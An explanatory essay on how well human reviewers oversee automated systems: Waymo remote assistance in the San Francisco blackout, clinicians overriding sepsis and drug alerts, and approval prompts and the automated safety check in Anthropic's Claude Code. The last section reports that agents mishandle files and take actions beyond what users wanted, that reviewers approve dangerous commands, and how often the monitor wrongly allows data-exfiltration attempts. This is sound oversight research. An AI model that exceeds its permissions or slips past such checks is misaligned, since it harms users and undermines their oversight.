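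Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes workers' help as advice that the software can accept or reject. According to the same letter to Markey, the software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. But cars that asked for confirmation at dark traffic signals needed a worker's approval before they could move, which made the worker a reviewer. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the taxi service, that a car that asks for confirmation at a junction waits until a worker has dealt with the request.

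### The evening of 20 December

The first traffic signals failed at about noon, but Waymo's cars had no notable trouble with them until about 5 pm, when requests for help rose far above their usual volume and responses slowed. Cars stood still at junctions without working signals and added to the congestion. At about 5.55 pm Waymo suspended the service and began to park its cars or call them back to the depot. The service resumed the next day, except in areas that still had no power.

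Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. This is the company's own figure and includes the easy hours before 5 pm, so it reveals little about how the cars performed at the peak. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

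Several accounts have misread the number of stops as the number of cars that stopped. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority both refer to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice as many as Waymo had in the area.

The harm was still serious. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved cars 62 times, and emergency crews had to move two cars themselves.

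Those crews had a telephone line to Waymo for such cases, but the blackout overwhelmed it at the same time as the remote assistance, so it was of little use as a backup. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, city dispatchers called the line 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on hold.

Text messages obtained by the San Francisco Chronicle show how the city reached Waymo's management instead. *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (Mass Transit, 2026) reports that Mayor Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, at 5.46 pm that a car was blocking a fire engine. The suspension came nine minutes later, though the texts don't show whether his message prompted it. At 8.24 pm she replied that all the locations he had reported were clear, and apologised that nobody had told him sooner.

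### Why average staffing misleads

In February 2026 Waymo told Congress that about 70 remote workers were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly one worker for every 43 vehicles. The fleet includes cars that are parked or charging, and the 70 include specialists who handle collisions, so the ratio for cars on the road could be higher or lower. Waymo withheld its own operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential.

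Even the exact ratio would be of little use for understanding a blackout. Waymo bases its staffing on the request rate by city and time of day, and on projected trips and mileage. Such forecasts work well when cars request help for unrelated reasons, because one car's difficulty in Phoenix does not make a car in Los Angeles more likely to request help. In a blackout, the same problem causes hundreds of cars to request help.

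Suppose a company has 300 cars on the road and 10 remote workers, and each request for help takes half a minute to answer. On a normal day each car sends one request an hour, so the workers are busy a quarter of the time and almost no car waits. When the power fails across the city, every car sends a request at its first dark traffic light. The workers can answer only 20 a minute, so the last car waits 15 minutes.

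The queue doesn't clear after those 15 minutes, because a car that gets an answer drives for two and a half minutes, reaches another dark signal and sends another request. The system settles with 50 cars moving and 250 standing still. If this lasts for one hour, the workers will have been busy for only 28 per cent of the whole day, and the company would look heavily overstaffed in a daily report.

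The company could respond in several ways. These figures assume evenly spaced requests once the first rush is over:

| Change | Cars stopped at any moment | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 of 300 | 12.5 minutes |
| Double the workers to 20 | 200 of 300 | 5 minutes |
| Raise the workers to 50 | 50 of 300 | Half a minute |
| Ask at one dark signal in ten | 6 of 300 | Half a minute |
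| Allow only 60 cars in the area | 10 of 60 | Half a minute |
| Wait at the kerb | 250 of 300, out of traffic | 12.5 minutes |

Doubling the staff helps little, because cars that get answers faster also send their next request sooner. Fifty workers would be enough, but on a normal day they would be busy 5 per cent of the time. Few companies would pay for that, although they could train other employees to answer requests in an emergency. Otherwise the company needs fewer requests, fewer cars or a place where cars can wait without doing harm.

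Waymo's workers serve the whole fleet, so when only San Francisco has trouble, those who would normally help cars in Phoenix can help there. But unless someone sets priorities, the cars in Phoenix then wait in the same queue. At the city's hearing in March 2026, a supervisor objected that some of the workers are in the Philippines. The distance delays communication by about a tenth of a second each way, which hardly matters compared with a wait of several minutes.

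Other companies told Markey how they would handle a shortage of remote workers. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, requires a truck to stay safe if nobody answers its request for help, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote workers are and will bring in more, transfer work to another centre or make fewer robotaxis available. This policy is close to the cap on review load that Reid and colleagues recommend, because Zoox can reduce service when it is short of reviewers. Neither company's letter includes evidence of how its plan would perform in a citywide emergency.

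### Cruise's ratio and its suspension

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was more open about its staffing in 2023. It had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*. Newsio's *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023) quotes the company as saying that cars spent 2 to 4 per cent of their time on the road in remote-assistance sessions, and that workers answered more than 98 per cent of sessions within three seconds. At 20 cars per assistant and 4 per cent of time in sessions, each assistant would have been busy 80 per cent of the time. A 25 per cent rise in requests would then have filled the rest of their time, a limit that prompt answers on ordinary days would not have revealed.

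Cruise lost its California permit for reasons other than staffing. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and regulators alleged that the company had withheld important details (Fortune, 2024). An internal investigation reconstructed nearly everything about the crash except exactly what the remote assistance team had seen. An owner who relies on remote workers therefore needs a record of what they saw and what they answered.

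### Waymo's remedies

Waymo's changes after the blackout used most of the six responses, and one of them gave the cars more freedom:

| What Waymo did | Type of response |
|---|---|
| Suspended rides and parked the cars | Stop |
| Let cars cross dark signals "more decisively", with fewer requests | The reverse of reducing authority |
| Gave cars information about regional power cuts | Improve verification |
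| Improved staffing for major incidents | Add capacity |
| Set priorities among problems, trained hotline staff and revised emergency procedures | Redesign roles |

Waymo also added an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals. The alert could shorten the 55 minutes between the surge and the suspension. But Waymo has not published a level that would trigger a suspension, so the alert is a warning rather than a stopping rule. In the invented example, a rule could limit the blackout area to 60 cars, the most that 10 workers could support. Waymo has the request data to calculate a similar limit for its fleet.

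Suspending the service doesn't clear the streets at once, because the cars still have to return past the same dark traffic signals. Waymo therefore had many of them park where they were and brought them back in waves. At 4 pm, the company told the Chronicle that its cars were still serving the city. Suspending service then would have left more time to park the cars and bring them back.

The staffing remedy is hard to assess. KQED reports that Waymo's incident response manager could not say at the March hearing how many extra people the company had hired for surges. He also would not commit to connecting Waymo's software to the fire and emergency departments' "avoid the area" notices, as the departments had requested.

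### Later incidents and California's new requirements

Another weakness emerged during gridlock around the Fourth of July holiday in 2026, when idling Waymos ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). Waiting is safe only as long as the battery lasts, so a plan for cars to wait also needs a time limit.

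*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that on 18 November several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams before Waymo paused service. Five days later, Waymo announced a pause across the Bay Area before forecast storms arrived (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). The later decision was an improvement because Waymo acted on a forecast instead of waiting for cars to get stuck. But neither the gridlock nor the floods tested the fix for dark signals, and Waymo's account of that fix is still supported only by the company's own statements.

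California's most relevant new requirement is that, from 1 July 2026, driverless car companies must staff a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds, under a state law called AB 1777. A company can't meet that limit in a citywide emergency without spare capacity or a quick way to call in more staff. The limit doesn't apply to the cars' own requests for help.

In April, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved rules that also let police cite companies for their cars' traffic violations (Zhou, 2026, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). Waymo had argued in January that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the Public Utilities Commission's rulemaking. It also opposed a fixed standard for how quickly passengers reach customer support, saying that staffing needs change as the cars improve.

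Regulators have since expanded some of Waymo's permissions and restricted others. In August, California Public Utilities Commission staff approved an updated passenger safety plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle, according to the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). On 17 November, state regulators barred the fleet from California's freeways after a series of safety incidents, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026).

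### Should the cars ask less often?

William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the Chronicle that the jams could have been resolved if the cars could have proceeded without the confirmation check. Waymo had introduced the check as a precaution in its early days, when it had far fewer cars. The check can also make things less safe, since a car waiting for permission can block an ambulance. And a worker who confirms hundreds of similar crossings may start to confirm them by habit, in which case waiting for confirmation adds very little safety.

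However, a car asks for help when its software is uncertain, so the crossings that prompt a request are probably harder than the rest. Police were directing traffic by hand at some junctions that evening, and a car that applied the four-way-stop rule there could have driven against an officer's signal. A wrong crossing can kill someone, whereas a stopped car usually just causes delay. Outage information also creates a new risk, because if Waymo marks the wrong area, every car there acts on the same mistake.

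The 7,000 crossings don't establish that Waymo's cars can cross safely without a worker's confirmation. Waymo has not said how many of the crossings followed one. Even if none did and none caused an injury, the true injury rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 2,300 crossings, because 7,000 is a small sample for a rare event.

The most useful number would be how often workers told a waiting car not to go. If they almost never did, Waymo lost little by dropping most of the checks. If they refused even 1 request in 100, it should keep the check for crossings that resemble those refusals, and run no more cars in a blackout than its workers can support. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should demand similar proof before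 the next disaster, by requiring a company that mishandled a blackout to show it can handle an earthquake.

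## Hospital alerts that clinicians override

Waymo has not said how often its remote workers told a waiting car not to go. Hospitals keep better records of the equivalent decision, because their prescribing software logs each time a clinician rejects its advice. Researchers have studied these rejections since 2000 and have usually found high rates, which can result from bad alerts, or from good judgement or inattention by clinicians.

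### How an alert reaches a clinician

When a doctor enters a prescription, software checks it against the patient's record and shows a warning if it finds a problem, such as an allergy, an interaction with another drug, a dose too high for someone with weak kidneys, or a duplicate of a drug the patient already takes. The doctor can cancel or change the order, or override the warning and prescribe the drug anyway, often after choosing a reason such as "will monitor" from a menu.

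Sepsis alerts are triggered by a patient's risk score rather than by an order. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives. The software recalculates each patient's score, typically every 15 minutes, and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. In the children's emergency departments described in *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025), the alert interrupts a nurse, and staff then hold a short meeting about the patient. Overriding a sepsis alert means dismissing it without acting on it. These overrides are harder to count than prescribing overrides because a doctor who closes the alert may already have started antibiotics.

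In both cases the software makes proposals and clinicians review them, so every alert adds to the review load. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that 5.1 million prescribed medications led to 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Inpatient orders produced more than three alerts for each drug. Reading every alert for ten seconds would take about 12,000 hours. Clinicians overrode 95 per cent of the alerts, and in 37.7 per cent of cases the records give no reason.

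### What a high override rate means

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of prescribing alerts. Average override rates ranged from 46.2 to 96.2 per cent. In many of the studies, pharmacists or physicians read patients' records and judged whether each override was appropriate, for example because the patient had taken the same drug before without trouble. The share they judged appropriate ranged from 29.4 to 100 per cent.

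One of the 23 studies, by Nanji and colleagues, covered outpatient prescribing between 2009 and 2011 and shows how little the override rate reveals:

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78% | 12% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's age | 79% | 39% |
| Cheaper or preferred drug available | 85% | 57% |
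| Interaction between two drugs | 60% | 12% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% |

Doctors overrode the first three types of alert at almost the same rate. They were nearly always right to override allergy alerts, which suggests that those alerts were poor. They were nearly always wrong to override alerts about kidney problems, so those alerts were probably useful and the doctors inattentive or overconfident. An owner who saw only the three override rates would have no reason to treat the allergy and kidney alerts differently.

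Even the share of appropriate overrides doesn't show whether anyone read the alerts. If 92 per cent of a hospital's allergy alerts were pointless, a doctor who dismissed every one unread would still be right 92 per cent of the time. Inattention shows only in the few alerts that deserved a response, so an owner should work out how often clinicians dismissed those. Five of the 23 studies looked at harm to patients, and Poly and colleagues list all five as finding more adverse drug effects after inappropriate overrides.

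Comparisons between hospitals are less reliable than comparisons within one. The share of appropriate overrides for drug interactions ranged from 0 to 95 per cent across the studies, partly because each research team wrote its own criteria. Reviewers within a study agreed closely, but this shows only that they applied those criteria consistently. The Saudi hospitals also reversed the pattern in the table, with allergy alerts among those that clinicians most often overrode wrongly. A hospital therefore can't safely copy another's list of alerts to ignore.

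### The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic patient records, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and each hospital chooses the threshold for an alert.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or 6.6 per cent. At an alert threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18 per cent. It flagged 33 per cent of sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and missed the other 1,709. It correctly raised no alert in 83 per cent of stays without sepsis (its specificity).

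Clinicians had treated most of the flagged cases promptly anyway. Only 183 of the 2,552 patients were flagged by the model and had not received antibiotics in time.

Epic replied that the threshold was relatively low and would suit a rapid response team that wanted to assess more patients, while attending physicians and nurses would need a higher one, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed two thirds of the cases and would have missed even more.

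The two sides also disagreed about the area under the curve, which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Michigan's figure was 0.63 and Epic's was 0.76 to 0.83. A researcher on the study said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

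Later results mostly supported the Michigan team. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies and got 0.65, with individual hospitals between 0.54 and 0.72. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments.

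The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) suggests a reason. When researchers used only data from before patients had tests or treatment for sepsis, the model did no better than a coin toss. It may have been picking up doctors' suspicions from the tests they ordered, so a doctor who dismisses such an alert may have already considered sepsis before the alert appeared.

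### Why most of the alerts were false

The share of alerts that are correct depends on how common the condition is as well as on the model. If p is the share of patients with sepsis, then

share correct = (p × sensitivity) / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)].

The top line counts correct alerts, and the bottom line adds the false ones. In 1,000 stays like Michigan's, 66 patients have sepsis and the model flags 22 of them. It also flags 159, or 17 per cent, of the 934 patients without sepsis. So 22 of the 181 alerts, or 12 per cent, are correct. The false alarms outnumber the correct alerts mainly because there are 14 times as many patients without sepsis as with it.

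Changing one number at a time shows what would help:

| Change to the Michigan figures | Share of alerts correct |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Sepsis in 1% of stays | 2% |
| Sepsis in 20% of stays | 33% |
| Sensitivity of 100% | 29% |
| Specificity of 95% | 32% |

If a model caught every case of sepsis but was no better at ruling it out, about 7 in 10 of its alerts would still be wrong. Staff could find the same software tolerable in intensive care, where sepsis is common, but exhausting on a ward where it is rare.

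An owner can compare the override rate with the result of this calculation. At Michigan, a clinician who acted on only the correct alerts would have dismissed 88 per cent of all alerts. An override rate of 95 per cent would mean that clinicians had dismissed at least 7 of every 12 correct alerts. But a rate of 88 per cent wouldn't prove that they had dismissed the right ones. The comparison also assumes one alert per stay, whereas a patient's score can pass the threshold repeatedly.

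### Michigan's pause in April 2020

Michigan switched off the sepsis alerts more than a year before the accuracy study appeared, because nurses reported far too many of them three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first Covid-19 patient. The hospital's clinical AI committee made the decision. It governed the model and could take it out of use, so it was in effect the model's accountable owner.

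Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later checked whether the nurses' impression matched the records. They compared the third week before each health system's first Covid-19 case with the third week after it:

| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in the 24 hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
| Sepsis alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
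| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | More than doubled |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the patients who remained were sicker on average, but that accounts for only part of the rise. If none of the patients who dropped out of the count had triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would have been spread over 6,634 patients, a rate of 14 per cent. The rest of the rise must have come from new patients, changes in those who stayed, or both.

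The committee's chair, Karandeep Singh, co-wrote two accounts that differ on whether the extra alerts were wrong. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call them spurious and attribute them to dataset shift, which occurs when a model is used on patients unlike those it was trained on. Covid-19 causes fever without bacterial sepsis, so fever became a less reliable sign of sepsis. The 24-hospital study treats dataset shift as only one possible explanation and didn't measure accuracy. Some alerts may have been correct warnings about very sick people.

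The committee had grounds to act either way. Singh told Piatek, in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only so many such alerts. An alert that nurses have no time to investigate does little good even if it is right. The weakness was in how the committee found out, because the pause followed complaints and apparently wasn't triggered by a limit set in advance. A daily count of alerts per patient would have shown the change. The average share across the 24 hospitals rose from 9 to 11 per cent in the first week after the first COVID-19 case and reached 15 per cent in the second.

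### What Epic changed, and later evaluations

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It added together the results of many decision trees instead of using a single weighted formula, and each hospital could train it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version by August 2025, while more than 100 still used the first. Michigan resumed alerts from the first version at some point before it adopted the second in November 2024.

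The new version ranks patients much better. In 2025 Currey and Tarabichi tested it in an emergency department and found an area under the curve of 0.90. Across 227,091 encounters at four health systems, Wong, Currey and colleagues found values from 0.82 to 0.92. They set the threshold at each health system so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases. Between 13 and 26 per cent of flagged patients then had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 per cent for the first version at the same sensitivity. Staff would check roughly four to eight flagged patients to find one case, compared with seven to fourteen using the first version.

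Those figures leave out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on the score then. This excluded 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers sensitivity there from 60 to about 42 per cent. Clinicians may have recognised many of these patients without help, but the alert did not contribute to their care.

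The share of correct alerts also depends on what counts as one alert. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine, using the version without local training. When they judged each stay once, by its highest relevant score, 14.5 per cent of alerts were correct. When they judged the scores hour by hour, about 4 per cent were correct, which is 24 false alerts for every true one. The second figure is closer to a nurse's experience of the system, although it depends on how far ahead the researchers looked for sepsis.

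The number of sepsis cases also depends on the definition used. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, recorded the second version's scores at Mass General Brigham without showing them to clinicians. One common definition gave 5,832 cases in 198,494 encounters, and another gave 2,366. Under the first definition, with a threshold of 9, the model caught 82.4 per cent of cases, and 11.4 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis.

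A silent trial is a good way to test such a system because the hospital learns how many alerts it would produce before any clinician has to handle them. The trial also keeps the alerts from influencing the antibiotic and culture orders that researchers use to decide who had sepsis.

### What each remedy does to load and to missed cases

Hospitals can reduce the alert load in several ways, but most of them miss some real cases. The evidence for these methods is uneven. The threshold figures below come from a comparison of two settings, the muting result comes from a simulation, and the other results are calculated from the studies above.

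| Remedy | Alerts that interrupt staff | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicate-drug alerts | All of that type disappear | Up to 48% of them may have been useful |
| Raise the threshold | Down about 79% | Up from 50% to 76% of cases |
| Rank by severity, with lower scores on a list | Down about 79% | No increase if someone checks the list |
| Send sepsis alerts to a dedicated team | Same total, about 22 flagged stays a day at Michigan | Still 67% of cases |
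| Mute alerts for eight hours after each one | Down substantially | Can hide the alert that matters |
| Switch off | None | At Michigan, 183 late-treated patients lose their alert |

Poly and colleagues suggest starting with alerts whose overrides are mostly appropriate, such as those for duplicate drugs. Their reasoning is incomplete because it leaves out the alerts that doctors accepted. In a second study by Nanji and colleagues, doctors overrode 52 per cent of duplicate-drug alerts, and reviewers judged 98 per cent of those overrides appropriate, which shows that the doctors recognised the useless alerts. But they accepted the other 48 per cent, some of which may have stopped a patient from receiving a double dose. Removing a type of alert is safer when doctors override almost every alert of that type and are almost always right to do so.

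Patel and colleagues report how another Epic model, which predicts whether patients will deteriorate, performed at two alert thresholds in a study of seven hospitals. For every 100 cases, a threshold of 41 produced about 830 alerts and caught 50 cases, while a threshold of 54 produced about 170 alerts and caught 24. Alerts at the higher threshold were more than twice as likely to be correct, but the model missed more than half the cases it had caught at the lower one.

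Missing some cases may be worth it to keep clinicians' attention. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes a hospital where an earlier sepsis alert had produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged. The replacement alert used a threshold meant to avoid alert fatigue and caught 76 per cent of cases, slightly below the target of 80.

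Ranking alerts by severity can keep the cases that a higher threshold would miss. With the same two settings, the 170 highest-scoring alerts would interrupt a clinician and the other 660 or so would go on a list, where 26 of them, about 4 per cent, would be real cases. The hospital would have to pay someone to read the list, because leaving it unread would miss the same cases as openly raising the threshold.

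A hospital could have a dedicated team read the alerts. At Michigan, the first sepsis model flagged about 22 hospital stays a day. If each check took 15 minutes, one nurse could complete them in five and a half hours, within a single shift. Repeated alerts for the same patient would add to that time. Bedside staff would be interrupted less often, but the team would miss patients the model never flagged and would know each patient less well than the ward nurse does.

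Wong, Currey and colleagues found that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours substantially reduced the total but did not make the remaining alerts accurate. In Tuttle and colleagues' hourly analysis, the same rule lowered the area under the curve from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. They think this is because patients who later develop sepsis often trigger a false alert first, which then suppresses the one that would have come in time. An owner who judged muting by the fall in alerts would miss this decline in performance.

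Switching off the alerts removes the review load entirely, and at Michigan it probably did patients little harm. The model flagged 183 patients whom clinicians treated late, about four a week, and staff would have had to check 38 flagged patients to find each one. Even then, an alert might not have led to earlier treatment.

Other alert systems may be more useful. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combines 18 studies and finds that patients had a 19 per cent lower risk of death where a sepsis alert was in use. Hospitals often introduce an alert together with training and new procedures, so the software may not account for the whole reduction. Still, the result is a good reason to measure an alert's benefit before switching it off permanently, though the committee needed less evidence for its temporary pause during an emergency.

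### Why an owner should sample accepted alerts too

Most of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked for mistakes only among overrides. People also make mistakes by accepting bad alerts. In the prescribing experiment described earlier, incorrect warnings increased errors. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* examined 200 overridden and 182 accepted drug alerts at a hospital and found that only 28 of the 382 were clinically relevant. Doctors therefore accepted at least 154 irrelevant alerts and may have changed sound prescriptions because of them. The researchers chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share of irrelevant alerts would probably be lower for alerts in general.

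Suppose a hospital has 10,000 drug alerts a month and clinicians override 9,000 of them. Reviewers examine 200 overridden and 200 accepted alerts, and find that 10 per cent of the overrides and 60 per cent of the acceptances were wrong. These rates imply 900 wrong overrides and 600 wrong acceptances a month. An owner who sampled only overrides would miss the wrong acceptances, which are 40 per cent of the mistakes, and might conclude that clinicians should trust the software more.

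How the hospital draws the sample also matters. For *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, researchers sampled 300 overridden warnings about drugs that can harm the kidneys, 200 from the group of prescribers that overrode most often and 100 from everyone else. The reviewers didn't know any prescriber's override rate, which made it harder to assume that a frequent overrider was careless. An owner who samples this way has to weight the results by the size of each group before reporting a rate for the whole hospital.

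After a clinician dismisses a sepsis alert, a hospital can follow the patient and see whether sepsis developed, whereas a bank cannot see whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan. An accepted drug alert is harder to judge because the patient never took the original prescription, so reviewers have to decide from the record whether it would have been safe.

Neither sample includes patients for whom the software raised no alert. *Automated electronic medical record sepsis detection in the emergency department* therefore also checked the records of some patients without alerts. At Michigan, 5.4 per cent of stays without an alert involved sepsis, so a random sample of 200 such stays would have contained about 11 missed cases.

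## Approval prompts in Anthropic's coding agent

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the original default in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent could read files freely, but it had to ask before changing a file or running a command, except for a few harmless ones. The user saw the proposed action and approved or refused it. Hospital alerts, by contrast, interrupt a clinician only when software finds a possible problem.

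Asking the user for approval first seemed a safe default. Some actions, such as deleting a database, may be irreversible, so a check afterwards comes too late. Others leave no trace in the finished code. If an agent reads a password file while fixing a bug, a colleague who reviews the fix wouldn't notice. Mitchell and colleagues add that testing before release can't cover every sequence of actions an agent might take, so someone has to supervise it while it runs. The user is a natural choice because they know what they asked for.

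### What the approval rate shows

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93 per cent of approval prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gave a figure of 97 per cent, without explaining the difference.

Anthropic infers that many users approve by reflex. The approval rate alone can't establish this, since most of the commands are probably harmless. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3 per cent of its permission requests, so they are evidently willing to refuse things. But people can dislike a plan for many reasons unrelated to danger, so even a careful user would probably reject more plans than commands.

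The approval rate also leaves out users who chose not to be prompted. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

Reading every prompt doesn't always help either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but a user who approves it also approves whatever the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that an action may not contain the information needed to judge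 it.

### What experienced users do differently

In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how people supervise Claude Code. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026) reports that new users approved all actions automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that experienced users did so more often. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions, according to the study's text in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

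Anthropic explains this as people switching from approving each step to watching the work and intervening. That is plausible, and an interruption is better evidence of attention than an approval, since the user must have noticed something. However, the figures don't measure how many harmful actions users missed, and a deletion can finish before anyone interrupts it. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

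Most of developers' interruptions of coding agents may have little to do with danger. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use these agents. When asked why they intervene, 65 per cent said the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, while 34 per cent said it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

The survey also offers more direct evidence of routine approval, as 64 per cent of respondents often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61 per cent among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so care with the code did not reliably extend to the actions. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to do so (70 per cent, against 43 per cent of the others). Wu and colleagues suggest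 that heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more, but the difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

These habits are self-reported, and the sample was not representative. The reports also don't explain why people approve repeatedly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that repeated approval may come from fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than from growing trust.

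### A dangerous command planted among the prompts

To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run that command, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

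The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6 per cent of the time. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only 6 that the check had allowed, so requiring both to approve every command would have stopped 943, barely more than the check alone.

Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain that decline, but not why testers approved about five in six of these commands near the start.

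The testers had no real project to lose, so people might be more careful with their own work. Anthropic also chose clearly dangerous commands, and a subtler set might have produced a smaller gap. Even so, the 13.6 per cent catch rate is much stronger evidence of inattention than the 97 per cent approval rate.

### Limits on reach and an automated check

Anthropic replaced most of the prompts in two stages. In October 2025 it introduced a sandbox, in which the operating system lets the agent and any program it starts change files only in certain folders and connect only to approved servers. The user gets a prompt only if the agent tries to go outside these limits. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut prompts by 84 per cent. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), the company argues that safety should rest on fixed limits like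 these and not only on prompts or the model's own safeguards.

The second replacement, called auto mode, uses an AI model to decide which actions may proceed. Reading files and editing code inside the project need no check, partly because a developer can review and undo those edits later. For most other actions, such as running commands, the model compares the proposed action with what the user asked for and with a list of things to block. The list includes destroying data, sending it outside the organisation and disabling security controls. A fast first pass flags anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reconsiders the flagged actions.

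When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or shuts down if it is running unattended. This stopping rule is based on the agent's behaviour, so it doesn't depend on a tired reviewer noticing a problem.

### How often the check is wrong

Anthropic measured the errors of an early version on three sets of actions:

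| Actions tested | Number | Type of error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents | 10,000 | Wrongly blocked | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Wrongly allowed | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Wrongly allowed | 5.7% |

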